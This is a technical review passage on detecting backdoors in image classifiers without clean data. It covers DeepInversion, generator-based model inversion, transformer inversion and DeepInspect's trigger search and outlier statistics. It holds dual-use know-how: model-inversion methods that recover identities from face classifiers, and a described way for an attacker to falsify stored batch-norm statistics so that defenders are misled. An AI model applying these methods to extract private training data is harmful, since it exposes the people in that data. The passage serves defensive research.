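| Images used for training | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student | VGG-11 teacher, VGG-11 student | VGG-11 teacher, ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise optimised for the class alone | 13.61% | 13.55% | 13.45% |
| With image priors | 29.98% | 36.59% | 39.67% |
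| With BN statistics | 91.43% | 84.16% | 83.82% |
| With the adaptive penalty | 93.26% | 90.78% | 90.36% |
| The teacher's own accuracy | 95.42% | 92.34% | 92.34% |

BN statistics account for most of the improvement in every column, between 44 and 61 percentage points. The teacher correctly classified the example images from every method, including the optimised noise, so its predictions would not have shown this improvement.

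These figures may be slightly optimistic for a defender who has no data. Yin and colleagues searched for the penalty weights that gave the best student, and a defender without clean images could not measure a student's accuracy on real ones.

A good student does not require realistic images either. DAFL, an earlier method, trains a generator from scratch against the teacher. Yin and colleagues describe its images as unrecognisable, but its ResNet-18 student reached 92.22% accuracy, slightly above the student trained with plain DeepInversion. The distillation test measures how well the teacher's outputs on the reconstructions convey the task. A trigger search depends on how those outputs change when a small patch of the image changes, which the test does not measure directly.

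Yin and colleagues also estimated how much information the stored statistics contain by replacing them with means and variances measured on randomly chosen real training images, again with VGG-11 as teacher and student. Plain DeepInversion then gave a student accuracy of 61.78% with statistics from one image, 80.94% with ten, 83.64% with 100 and 84.53% with 1,000. The stored statistics gave 84.44%, so for this purpose they were about as useful as statistics from several hundred clean images.

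### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a much harder test, with 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Yin and colleagues inverted a ResNet-50 and used four other ImageNet classifiers to label the results. The least successful, VGG-11, recognised 80.1% of the DeepInversion images, compared with 6.7% of images made with DeepDream's priors. For ResNet-18, the figures were 94.4% and 28.0%. The reconstructions therefore contain features that differently built networks have also learned, not just quirks of the ResNet-50.

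They also report the Inception Score, which rises when a separate classifier confidently assigns each picture to one class and the pictures cover many classes. DeepInversion scored 60.6 and DeepDream 6.2. BigGAN, a generator trained on real ImageNet photographs, scored at least 178.

For distillation, they generated 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy and trained a new ResNet-50, the student, on them. The student reached 73.8% after 250 passes through the images, with training that blended pairs of images, and 68.0% in a shorter run of 90 passes without blending. Under the same conditions as the shorter run, 215,000 real ImageNet photographs gave 76.1%, and 127,000 photographs from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, gave 72.3%. A defender with a classifier of ordinary objects might therefore do better to download public photographs than to invert the network.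 Reconstruction is more useful for something like the rare-disease classifier.

Pruning, which removes filters to make a network smaller, is closer to backdoor removal, because the network needs retraining to repair the damage. Removing 20% of ResNet-50's filters cut its accuracy from 76.1% to 16.6%. Retraining brought it back to 72.0% on DeepInversion images, 73.3% with adaptive ones added, 73.8% on MS COCO and 74.9% on 100,000 real ImageNet images. When half the filters were removed, the differences were larger, with accuracies after retraining of 55.9%, 60.7%, 66.0% and 69.8% in the same order. The reconstructions were adequate for repairing light damage but noticeably worse than photographs for repairing heavy damage.

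The reconstructed pictures keep the distinctive parts of an object, such as a bear's head, and simplify the rest to green for grass or blue for sea. Yin and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have discarded background details that were unnecessary for classification, or that starting every image from the same kind of noise makes the results alike.

Generating 215,000 images took 2,800 GPU-hours. Starting at 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging the images reduced this to about 260 GPU-hours. A trigger search can use a far smaller base set. At the faster method's reported rate of 84 images every six minutes on one GPU, 1,000 images would take a little over an hour.

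### What a mean and a variance leave open

Suppose one channel gives +1 for every image of class A and −1 for every image of class B, and the training set contains equal numbers of each. The stored mean is 0 and the stored variance is 1. Now take a batch of perfect class A images. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 0, so the penalty is

$$|1-0| + |0-1| = 2.$$

A balanced batch of perfect A and B images has a penalty of 0. The batch of A alone could reach 0 only if half its images gave −1, the value that belongs to class B. The penalty therefore pushes correct images towards the wrong class, and only the class loss counteracts this. This is a problem for anyone who wants images of a single class. To search for a source-specific backdoor that affects only stop signs, for example, it would be better to reconstruct stop signs in batches with other signs and pick them out afterwards.

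Mixing the classes evenly may not be enough. If class A had made up three quarters of the training set, the stored mean would be 0.5 and the variance 0.75. A balanced batch of perfect images would then incur a penalty of $0.5+0.25=0.75$. The network's file does not normally record the class proportions.

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) describes a similar problem that arises when engineers adjust a network's feature statistics to suit new images. In its example, a class has two distinct clusters of feature values, and one becomes more common in the new data. Moving the mean back to its old position displaces features that were already correct, so a previously accurate network becomes less accurate.

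An obvious remedy is to store a separate mean and variance for each class. Xiao and He did so in a 2024 method called LPLD, which *Hard Labels In!* (2025) describes. For a batch $C_c$ containing only class $c$, it uses the penalty

$$\sum_l \big\lVert\mu_l(C_c)-\bar\mu_{l,c}\big\rVert_2^2 + \sum_l \big\lVert\sigma_l^2(C_c)-\bar\sigma_{l,c}^2\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

In the example, class A would have its own mean of 1 and variance of 0, so a perfect batch of A would no longer be penalised. LPLD also increases the variety within each class. But computing class-wise statistics requires running the original training images through the network, so a defender who has only the trained network can't use LPLD.

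**Correlations.** Batch-normalisation layers don't store correlations between channels, so the penalty can miss unrealistic combinations of features. For example, one channel might detect a triangular outline and a second a red border, each again with values +1 and −1. In the training images the two features always occur together, and each appears in half the images. If half the reconstructions have only a triangle and the other half only a red border, each channel still has mean 0 and variance 1, so the penalty is 0. Only the average product of the two channels differs, at +1 for the real images and −1 for the reconstructions. A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 such pairs, and it stores none of their products. Ioffe and Szegedy considered normalising all channels jointly, which would have involved these products, but decided against it because it requires a lot of computation and a batch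 is often too small to estimate so many correlations.

The penalty does not ensure that the reconstructions are diverse. A batch of 128 copies of one perfect A image and 128 copies of one perfect B image has a penalty of 0. In convolutional layers, the variance includes variation between positions within each image as well as between images, so even a batch with little variety can match the stored value. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model*, compared 10,000 synthetic images from each of several methods with real ImageNet photographs. DeepInversion had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.09, which roughly means that half of its reconstructions resembled some real photograph, but only 9% of the real photographs resembled any reconstruction.

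The statistics also don't determine the shape of a single channel's distribution. Yin and colleagues assume that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which a mean and variance describe completely. The channel in the example has only two values, but a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 would satisfy the penalty just as well, although most of its values lie closer to zero than those of either class.

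### Why the deepest layers help most

Later layers recover some of the missing information because their channels respond to combinations of earlier channels. Suppose a channel in the next layer outputs 1 when an image contains both a triangle and a red border, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.5 over the real images and 0 over the faulty reconstructions, so the penalty at that layer is positive for those reconstructions.

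He and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. For any number of classes, they construct a small network and a set of synthetic images that match the first layer's statistics exactly and have as low a class loss as desired. A student trained on those images still performs no better than chance on real ones. Two parts of an object occur at the same position in the real images but at different positions in the synthetic ones. This difference changes the second layer's means and variances but not the first layer's.

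They also tested real networks by matching the statistics of one block of layers at a time. With a ResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-10, matching an early block produced students barely better than those trained without BN statistics. Matching only the deepest block worked almost as well as matching all 36 layers.

The one-channel example helps explain why. Suppose the class loss is low only if class A images average at least +1 and class B images at most −1. If a balanced batch also matches the stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, the average of its squared values is exactly 1. Any scatter around +1 or −1 would push that average above 1, so every A image must give +1 and every B image −1.

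He and colleagues extend the argument to the many channels of the final layer. The guarantee holds there if the real images of each class cluster tightly around one point, as they often nearly do in networks trained for long enough, and it weakens if the clusters are loose. In another constructed example, the background of every synthetic image indicates its class, while real backgrounds are unrelated to the object. The means and variances of the real and synthetic images match exactly at the deepest layer, yet a student trained on the synthetic images learns mostly from the background and scores at chance on real ones. Both examples are artificial, so they show that matching can fail, but not how often.

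The early layers may still matter for backdoor detection. Blocks were compared by student accuracy rather than backdoor detection, and a trigger such as the white square is a small local pattern of the kind that early layers respond to. If a reconstruction has unnatural fine texture, the square might affect it differently from a natural image, even when the deepest features look right.

### Improvements since DeepInversion

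Most later methods keep the BN penalty but use it to train a randomly initialised generator instead of optimising pixels directly. *Always Be Dreaming* (2021) explains that optimising images one batch at a time is inefficient. The generator learns only from the teacher, so it still needs no photographs.

*Coupling the Generator with Teacher for Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CPNet, a method whose generator is designed to approximate the inverse of the teacher, and reports faster generation than earlier methods. NAYER (2024) feeds its generator a text embedding of the class name, which is a list of numbers that represents the name's meaning. UniDFKD, the method by He and colleagues, has a language model write 200 captions per class and uses the captions' embeddings to steer every block of the generator. It also adds a penalty that encourages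 the evidence for a class to appear near the centre of the image. When the teacher has BN statistics, UniDFKD matches those as well.

He and colleagues compare these methods using a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 89.69% | 61.32% | 55.98% |
| NAYER | 95.21% | 77.54% | 78.60% |
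| CPNet | 95.26% | 77.68% | not reported |
| UniDFKD | 95.33% | 77.37% | 83.08% |
| Student trained on real images | 95.20% | 77.10% | 84.72% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the newer methods match a student trained on real images and differ very little from each other. They differ more on larger images, where UniDFKD comes within two points of real data. DeepInversion's 89.69% is slightly below the 91.43% in Yin and colleagues' own experiment, so small differences between laboratories' results probably mean little.

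UniDFKD needs informative class names, a language model to write captions and a pretrained text encoder to turn them into embeddings. It would have no basis for captions if an uploaded model's classes were labelled only 0 to 42. Its preference for central objects may also not suit pathology slides, satellite pictures or industrial inspection, as He and colleagues warn. They report timings only for a teacher without batch normalisation. The whole distillation from that teacher on CIFAR-10 took 3.36 hours with UniDFKD and 36.87 hours with DeepInversion.

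A different line of work brings in a diffusion model, a pretrained network that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. *Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that an earlier distillation method based on diffusion, DM-KD, had left the teacher's BN statistics unused. Kim and colleagues use them to steer Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that generates pictures from text. At each step $t$ their method decodes the unfinished picture $z_t$ into pixels $D(z_t)$, passes it through the classifier and measures the mismatch $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BN}}$ with the stored means and variances. It then adjusts the picture before continuing:

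$$\tilde z_t = z_t - \eta\,\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BN}}\big(D(z_t)\big).$$

The method also learns an extra word for each class by adjusting the word's embedding until the classifier assigns the finished pictures to that class. This resolves ambiguous labels. For the label "tiger cat", Stable Diffusion alone generated a tiger, while the guided version generated the striped domestic cat that the ImageNet class contains.

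On ImageNet, recall rose from DeepInversion's 0.09 to 0.77. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike, fell from 187.63 to 30.31. A ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-34 teacher reached 41.68% accuracy, compared with 43.30% when trained on real images and 4.67% when trained on DeepInversion images. Yin and colleagues obtained 73.8% with DeepInversion, but they used a larger network, more images and a different training schedule. Kim and colleagues' schedule gave low accuracy even with real images, so their comparison probably understates how well DeepInversion can perform.

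Stable Diffusion gave a student accuracy of 33.02% even without guidance from the classifier. The BN statistics and the learned words together added less than nine points, so most of the accuracy came from what the diffusion model had already learned about photographs. This helps less with unusual pictures. When Kim and colleagues inverted a classifier trained on sketches, the method reproduced the plain backgrounds and dark tones but had difficulty drawing the objects.

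## Reconstruction with a pretrained generator, and networks without batch normalisation

A pretrained generator can guide inversion even without BN statistics. The defender searches over the generator's input codes instead of editing pixels directly. This is the main alternative to using BN statistics, and it also works on networks without batch normalisation.

### Searching over codes

Most methods of this kind use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a random code $z$ into a picture, and the discriminator $D$ gives higher scores to pictures that resemble the training photographs. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *The Secret Revealer*, proposed generative model inversion (GMI). The method first trains a GAN on public images, such as photographs of people the inspected classifier has never seen. It then looks for the code

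$$\hat z = \arg\min_z\ \Big[-D\big(G(z)\big) - \lambda \log f_c\big(G(z)\big)\Big]$$

and returns the picture $G(\hat z)$. The first term measures realism and is low when the discriminator gives the picture a high score. The second is the class loss of plain inversion, with a weight $\lambda$ of 100. The search takes 1,500 gradient steps from each of five random codes and keeps the result with the lowest class loss.

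By the chain rule, the gradient of the class loss with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z\,\ell = J_G(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x\,\ell,$$

where the matrix $J_G(z)$ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. A 64-by-64 colour picture has 12,288 pixel values, whereas a typical code for a picture of that size has about 100 numbers. At any point, the search can therefore move the picture in at most 100 independent directions. If the generator draws smooth faces, static and checkerboards lie almost entirely outside those directions, and the parts of the gradient that would produce them drop out.

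Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested GMI on networks trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using a GAN trained on other people from the same collection. A separate face classifier recognised the intended person in 28% to 46% of the reconstructions, depending on the inspected network. It recognised none of the images from plain inversion, although the inspected networks had classified those correctly. It also recognised none of the faces generated without the class loss, although they looked natural, so the identities in the reconstructions came from the inspected network.

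The generator can be trained without examples of the classes to be reconstructed. With a GAN trained on the digits 0 to 4, GMI reached 80% on a classifier of the digits 5 to 9, compared with 40% for plain inversion. On a classifier of seven chest diseases, with a GAN trained on X-rays showing other diseases, GMI reached 71% and plain inversion 14%, the same as guessing among seven classes.

GMI's GAN training depends on the inspected network, because one loss term rewards the generator when different latent codes produce different features in that network. A platform with thousands of uploaded networks would have to train a GAN for each one or leave this term out.

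### StyleGAN and its codes

*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) reuses one public generator for many classifiers. The generator, StyleGAN2, first converts $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, then draws the picture from $w$. *MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) explains that it is better to search over $w$ because similar faces have nearby codes $w$. Their codes $z$ are scattered over many small regions, so a search over $z$ easily gets stuck.

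Searching over $w$ has its own difficulty, because the codes of normal faces form an irregular cloud and the optimiser can wander out of it into distorted pictures. An and colleagues found that the numbers follow nearly Gaussian distributions one step earlier, just before the final operation that produces $w$. After each update they convert $w$ back to these numbers, $p$, and limit each one to within a standard deviation of its mean:

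$$p_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(p_i,\ \mu_i-\sigma_i),\ \mu_i+\sigma_i\big).$$

*A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (2024) optimises $w$ first and then the features inside the generator, which gives the search more freedom.

Struppek and colleagues, like An and colleagues, dropped GMI's realism term. An and colleagues found that a StyleGAN discriminator gave blurry GMI faces higher realism scores than CelebA photographs. They suspect that by the end of training a discriminator detects only fine differences between photographs and its own generator's pictures. When Struppek and colleagues added a discriminator term back, their method's success rate fell from 93.95% to 79.43%. They had expected this because the term pulls pictures towards the generator's training images and away from the classifier's.

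Two other changes had effects of similar size. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss whose gradient does not vanish at high confidence raised the success rate from 76.02% to 93.95%. Discarding unstable results raised it from 80.46% to the same 93.95%. To do this, the method crops each of 200 finished pictures at random 100 times and keeps the 50 pictures whose crops the classifier recognises most consistently.

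These changes matter most when the generator's training images differ from the classifier's. In one comparison, the generators were trained on portraits with hair and background, and the classifier on tightly cropped faces. GMI succeeded 13.11% of the time and Plug & Play 88.46%. The method of *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (2022), which learns a distribution of codes for each class, reached 61.63%. It took at least 35 minutes per class, while Plug & Play made 200 images in about five minutes.

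### What each prior needs and how it fails

DeepInversion needs the network's weights and intact batch-normalisation layers, but no outside images. Using a generator requires either a large collection of related images to train it on or a generator already trained on such a collection, but it can work with query access alone. An and colleagues replace gradients with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the codes that score best. *Breaking the Black-Box* (2024) also searches a public StyleGAN2 without gradients.

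An and colleagues compared the two priors on faces. With its default settings, DeepInversion produced something close to noise. When they cut the weight of the variance penalty to a hundredth of its default, facial features appeared, but the faces overlapped and the eyes were misplaced. The stored statistics describe each channel separately and contain little information about where features lie relative to each other. Even with extra penalties to encourage two eyes and one nose in the right places, the results were worse than a generator's.

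When reconstruction with a generator fails, the result may be a realistic face of the wrong person. A classifier only has to learn the features that distinguish its classes, and the generator fills in the rest using what it learned from other photographs. If the classifier recognises someone mainly by their glasses, it will assign many faces with similar glasses to that person, and the shape of the nose in the reconstruction will come from the generator. Struppek and colleagues show three quite different faces that a classifier assigned to one person with confidence close to 1.

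Such failures also distort the success rates above. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructions that did not look like the intended person and tested them on separate classifiers of the kind researchers use to measure success. The classifiers classified between 73.95% and 97.55% of these reconstructions as the intended person. When Ho and colleagues paired photographs of strangers with randomly chosen identities, the same classifiers matched fewer than 1% of the photographs to the paired identity.

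A trigger search does not depend on reconstructing the right person, so inflated success rates matter less for backdoor detection than for privacy. Ho and colleagues argue that the rates are inflated because many of these faces contain features that affect classifiers trained on the same data but not people. That explanation is more troubling for backdoor detection, because a classifier that relies on such features to accept a face may also react abnormally when a small patch of the face changes.

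Generators also do worse when their training images are less suitable. Struppek and colleagues attacked a CelebA classifier with one generator trained on photographs and another trained on faces from works of art. The success rate was 82.96% with photographs and 37.14% with art. They attributed the lower rate to the limited variety of the art collection.

### A CelebA generator and a PubFig classifier

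Chen and colleagues poisoned a classifier trained on PubFig, which has 13,600 photographs of 83 public figures, and repaired it using a generator trained on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. The method is data-free in the sense used here if CelebA counts as a different distribution, but CelebA is about 15 times the size of PubFig, and some people may well appear in both because both contain photographs of famous people.

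To test whether the CelebA photographs alone could account for the result, Chen and colleagues ran the same repair directly on them, using the poisoned network's own predictions as labels. The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by attack success rate, for three triggers.

| Base set for the repair | Watermark | Square | Blended image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92%, 100% | 92%, 100% | 91%, 100% |
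| Real PubFig images | 86%, 3% | 84%, 4% | 88%, 44% |
| CelebA photographs | 6%, 4% | 2%, 0.2% | 6%, 6% |
| Plain pixel inversion | 13%, 23% | 18%, 1% | 12%, 78% |
| GMI with a CelebA generator | 83%, 10% | 74%, 6% | 83%, 82% |

Using the CelebA photographs destroyed almost all of the classifier's accuracy, so the low attack success rates in that row don't show a successful repair. Chen and colleagues note that labelling outside images this way can leave some classes with few examples or none. GMI instead searches for a suitable face for every class. It preserved most of the accuracy, so the inspected network contributed information that the photographs lacked. However, the repair barely worked against the blended trigger, where even real images left an attack success rate of 44%.

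The generator's training images do not have to match the classifier's very closely. For a classifier of German traffic signs, Chen and colleagues trained the generator on Chinese signs. With a square trigger, the classifier had 86% accuracy and a 10% attack success rate after repair using GMI, compared with 96% and 1% after repair using real German signs.

They also varied the generator's training set for a poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier, using FreD, their refinement of GMI. Tiny ImageNet gave 89% accuracy and a 2% attack success rate, while Caltech-256, another collection of everyday objects, gave 80% and 24%. Caltech-256 was slightly closer to CIFAR-10 by their measure of distance between datasets, but it has only 30,609 images, perhaps too few to train a good GAN. This is mildly encouraging for the rare-disease classifier, because the defender might be able to train the generator on many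 scans of common diseases, as in the X-ray experiment with GMI, provided that the type of scan is common.

### Folded batch normalisation

A network built with batch normalisation may reach the defender without its statistics, because engineers often merge each finished layer into the convolution before it, a step known as folding. Suppose the convolution computes $Wx+b$ for one channel. The layer then outputs

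$$\gamma\,\frac{Wx+b-\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta = W'x+b',$$

$$W'=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,W, \qquad b'=\beta+\frac{\gamma\,(b-\bar\mu)}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2+\epsilon}}.$$

The folded network stores only $W'$ and $b'$. Its predictions are the same, but the defender can't work out $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ from the folded weights. For example, if $b=\beta=0$, $\bar\mu=2$ and $\epsilon$ is ignored, the folded layer multiplies $W$ by 0.25 and adds $-0.5$ both when $\gamma=1$ and $\bar\sigma=4$ and when $\gamma=0.5$ and $\bar\sigma=2$, although the variance is a quarter as large in the second case.

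This calculation also means that an attacker could falsify the statistics without removing them. Changing $\bar\sigma$ from 4 to 2 and halving $\gamma$ leaves every prediction unchanged, but DeepInversion would then aim for the wrong variance. The attacker can also change $\bar\mu$ and adjust $\beta$ to compensate. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal either change, so the defender has to trust the supplier to include the statistics and to leave them as training produced them.

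A defender with a folded network can ask for the original version. They could also run suitable images through the network to measure new statistics, but the method is then no longer data-free if those images come from the training distribution. A generator avoids the need for these statistics, since GMI's objective uses only the network's final output.

### Why transformers have no stored statistics

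Vision transformers never had such statistics. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers exchange information between tokens through attention, which computes how much each token should draw on each of the others. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales one token $u$ at a time:

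$$y_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{u_j-\mu(u)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(u)+\epsilon}}+\beta_j,$$

where $\mu(u)$ and $\sigma^2(u)$ are the mean and variance of the $D$ numbers in that token. They do not depend on other images, so the layer can compute them afresh whenever it processes an image and has no need for running averages. The file contains only the learned $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$. Before these are applied, every token has mean 0 and variance close to 1, whether it came from a photograph or from static, so there is nothing useful to match there.

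*InvCoSS* (2025), a method for medical images, collects the missing statistics after training by running the whole training set through the transformer once and recording the mean and variance of the features in each block. Whoever trained the network could publish these numbers with it, but a defender who has only the weights can't reproduce them.

### Inverting vision transformers

*Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the BN penalty and uses the class loss with total variation. Its contribution is mainly speed. The model predicts the class from a special token, and that token's attention to each patch indicates how much the patch matters. After 50, 100, 200 and 300 steps, the method discards the 30% of remaining patches with the lowest attention, so about a quarter are left at the end ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). This made inversion 3.79 times as fast on DeiT-Base,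 a common vision transformer.

They first tested the images by using them for quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and requires sample images to find the range of the activations. DeiT-Base's ImageNet accuracy was 81.85% before quantisation. Afterwards it was 11.09% with random noise as the samples, 75.99% with images from ordinary inversion and 77.51% with images from the sparse version. PSAQ-ViT, an earlier method that adds a penalty based on similarities between patches, reached 76.73% but was slower than both inversion methods. However, finding activation ranges is an easy test, and 32 images were enough.

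Distillation gave less consistent results. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller network DeiT-Tiny as both teacher and student, the student reached 69.51% accuracy when trained on ordinary reconstructions and 90.08% when trained on sparse ones, compared with the teacher's 90.23%. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of reconstruction gave almost equal accuracy. Hu and colleagues used students already trained on ImageNet and trained only their final layer, so these results provide much less evidence about the reconstructions than the earlier DeepInversion experiments, in which students started from random weights.

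Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, dispute that low-attention patches are useless. They kept the patches with the highest attention, those with the lowest, a random selection, or those at the top of the image. After full optimisation, students trained on the four sets scored between 92.52% and 92.75%. Their method periodically sets aside the most attended patches as a finished partial image and keeps optimising the others, so one run yields several partial images. Inversion is up to ten times as fast as with whole images. After quantisation and retraining on 10,000 reconstructions, DeiT-Base reached 80.15% with images missing three quarters of their patches, compared with 80.19% with whole images.

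Heo and Choi also measured the teacher's confidence in the reconstructions. It was concentrated near 1 for ordinary and sparse inversion, but spread broadly for their method, much as it does for real images. The broader spread could help a trigger search, because a real trigger may be too weak to change a prediction made with extreme confidence. However, much of the spread comes from images that the method set aside before the optimiser had finished with them.

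The missing patches are a more basic problem for a trigger search. The search compares how much of an image each candidate trigger has to cover, and it should be able to place a trigger anywhere, including the bottom right corner where the white square was. That corner is often empty in a partial image. The defender could fill the gaps, but the network would then be classifying an image that had not been optimised as a whole. Whole images avoid this problem but are slow to make. Heo and Choi report about an hour for 128 of them on DeiT-Base, so a base set of 1,000 would take nearly eight hours.

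## From reconstructed images to a verdict on the network

With a base set of reconstructions, a defender can follow the Neural Cleanse method of searching for a small trigger for each class, comparing the triggers' sizes, and flagging the network if one class needs an unusually small trigger. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) describes this kind of search as a dominant strategy for inspecting finished networks, although it proposes an alternative. Without clean images, the strategy depends on several assumptions that can fail separately.

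### The argument behind the verdict

Let $\Delta_{k\to c}$ be the size of the smallest change that moves images of class $k$ to class $c$. A search over the whole base set has to move every other class to $c$ with a single pattern, so the size $s_c$ that it finds can't be smaller than the hardest of these moves:

$$s_c \ \ge\ \max_{k\neq c}\ \Delta_{k\to c}.$$

The argument for detection has three premises:

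1. Reconstructions can stand in for clean images, so the search finds roughly the same sizes on both.
2. A backdoor makes its target class $t$ unusually easy to reach. If a trigger of size $\tau$ works on images of every class, a perfect search finds $s_t\le\tau$.
3. The target class shows up as an outlier, because the other classes need changes that are much larger than $\tau$ and similar to one another.

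Poor reconstructions can hide a real backdoor or suggest one that does not exist. Suppose that, on real photographs, the target class of a poisoned network needs a trigger of size 12 and every other class needs about 50. If the reconstructions have such extreme class scores that the target class needs 45, the comparison no longer exposes the backdoor. The same happens if the reconstructions are so fragile that every class needs only 12. If they are fragile towards just one class, that class looks like a target even in a clean network.

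Some backdoors do not make the target class easy to reach from every other class. A large trigger makes $\tau$ large. A source-specific trigger lowers only one $\Delta_{k\to t}$, so the maximum over $k$ barely changes. *BAN* (2024) reports that searching for pixel-level triggers and then testing median deviations is ineffective against backdoors designed to act in the network's hidden representations.

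A small trigger also does not stand out if many classes have one. In an all-to-all backdoor, every class is a target, so all the trigger sizes may be small. A two-class network gives only two sizes, which are too few to identify an outlier.

Even when all three premises hold, they imply only that a backdoor produces an outlier. To infer a backdoor from an outlier, the defender also needs to know that clean networks rarely produce outliers, so tests on clean networks matter as much as tests on poisoned ones.

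### How DeepInspect searches for triggers

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, present their method as the first to detect backdoors without clean training data or a trusted network for comparison. It begins with plain inversion. For each class $t$, gradient descent minimises

$$1-f_t(x)+\mathrm{AuxInfo}(x),$$

where the last term is an optional constraint on the image. The method does not use BN statistics. In the timing experiments, it made only five images per class.

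DeepInspect then trains a second network, $G(z,t)$, which takes a random code $z$ and a class $t$ and returns a trigger. Adding this trigger to a reconstruction $x$ should make the inspected network $D$ predict $t$. $G$ starts from random weights and is separate from the pretrained generators used for reconstruction. It learns triggers for all classes at once, whereas Neural Cleanse repeats its search for each class.

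The weights of $D$ stay fixed while three losses train $G$. The first is low when the triggers work:

$$L_{\mathrm{trigger}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log D_t\big(x+G(z,t)\big)\big].$$

The second comes from GAN training:

$$L_{\mathrm{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\big(D_{\mathrm{prob}}(x+G(z,t))-1\big)^2\big].$$

Chen, Fu and colleagues include this loss to make triggered images indistinguishable from the originals. But the discriminator is the inspected classifier, which never learned to recognise generated images, so it is unclear how much this loss adds to the first.

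The third loss limits the trigger's size:

$$L_{\mathrm{pert}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\big(0,\ \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1-\theta\big)\big].$$

DeepInspect's size penalty, $L_{\mathrm{pert}}$, is the amount by which a trigger's size exceeds a threshold $\theta$ that the defender chooses. The total loss is $L_{\mathrm{trigger}}+\gamma_1L_{\mathrm{GAN}}+\gamma_2L_{\mathrm{pert}}$, with weights that make the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time. DeepInspect later uses the size penalty to compare the classes, so if $\theta$ exceeds the size of every recovered trigger, all the penalties are zero and no class can stand out.

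For networks that take large images, training $G$ took too much computation and was too unstable. DeepInspect therefore first trains an auto-encoder on the reconstructions, which learns to compress an image into a short code and then decode it. $G$ produces these codes, and the decoder turns them into triggers.

Chen, Fu and colleagues call the method black-box because it does not examine the network's internal structure. As Dong and colleagues point out, it still needs gradients computed through the network, so a defender who can only submit queries could not use it in this form.

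### The outlier test on ten classes

DeepInspect modifies the outlier test of Neural Cleanse. Because only unusually small triggers are suspicious, it measures the spread using just the classes below the median. Suppose a search on a ten-class network returns the sizes

$$48,\ 50,\ 52,\ 55,\ 47,\ 51,\ 49,\ 53,\ 50,\ 12.$$

The median is 50. The sizes below it are 12, 47, 48 and 49, which lie 38, 3, 2 and 1 away from it. The median of these distances is 2.5. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution, gives about 3.7. The score of the last class, which Chen, Fu and colleagues call its deviation factor, is

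$$\frac{|12-50|}{3.7}\approx 10.$$

This is far above the cutoff of 2. The class with size 47 scores only 0.8, so the test flags the last class alone.

The test depends on how tightly the other sizes cluster. A clean network might have the sizes 46, 49, 49, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 55. The median is again 50, but the typical distance below it is only 1, so the class with size 46 scores 2.7 and causes a false alarm. A trigger only 8% smaller than the median is weak evidence of a backdoor.

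Several target classes can prevent one another from being detected. If three classes have size 12 and the others have sizes 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 and 55, most of the sizes below the median belong to targets, so the scaled deviation rises to about 54 and each target scores only 0.7. Neural Cleanse's two-sided test gives each target 8.2, because the classes above the median keep its estimate of the spread small.

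Chen, Fu and colleagues associate the cutoff of 2 with a 5% significance level, but the test applies it to each class separately. If the sizes in clean networks were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of classes would lie more than two standard deviations below the median. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 21% with ten classes and 63% with 43. A face-recognition network with 2,622 classes would have about 60 false outliers. None of the clean networks in the DeepInspect experiments crossed the cutoff, so their sizes must have been more regular than this calculation assumes, but those of other clean networks may not be.

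### What DeepInspect detected

The experiments used two backdoor attacks, BadNets and TrojanNN. BadNets is the method behind the traffic-sign example. TrojanNN designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, then retrains part of the network. TrojanNN itself uses model inversion to make training images when the attacker has none.

| Poisoned network | Classes | Trigger | Deviation factor |
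|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 4-by-4 square | 3.59 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 4-by-4 square | 3.15 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 40-by-40 patch | 3.82 |
| VGGFace, square | 2,622 | about 7% of the image | 6.91 |
| VGGFace, watermark | 2,622 | about 7% of the image | 6.68 |

All five poisoned networks scored above 2, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. Chen, Fu and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and reported averages, but repeating the detection on one network gives little information about how much scores vary between networks. If there were five clean networks and none raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

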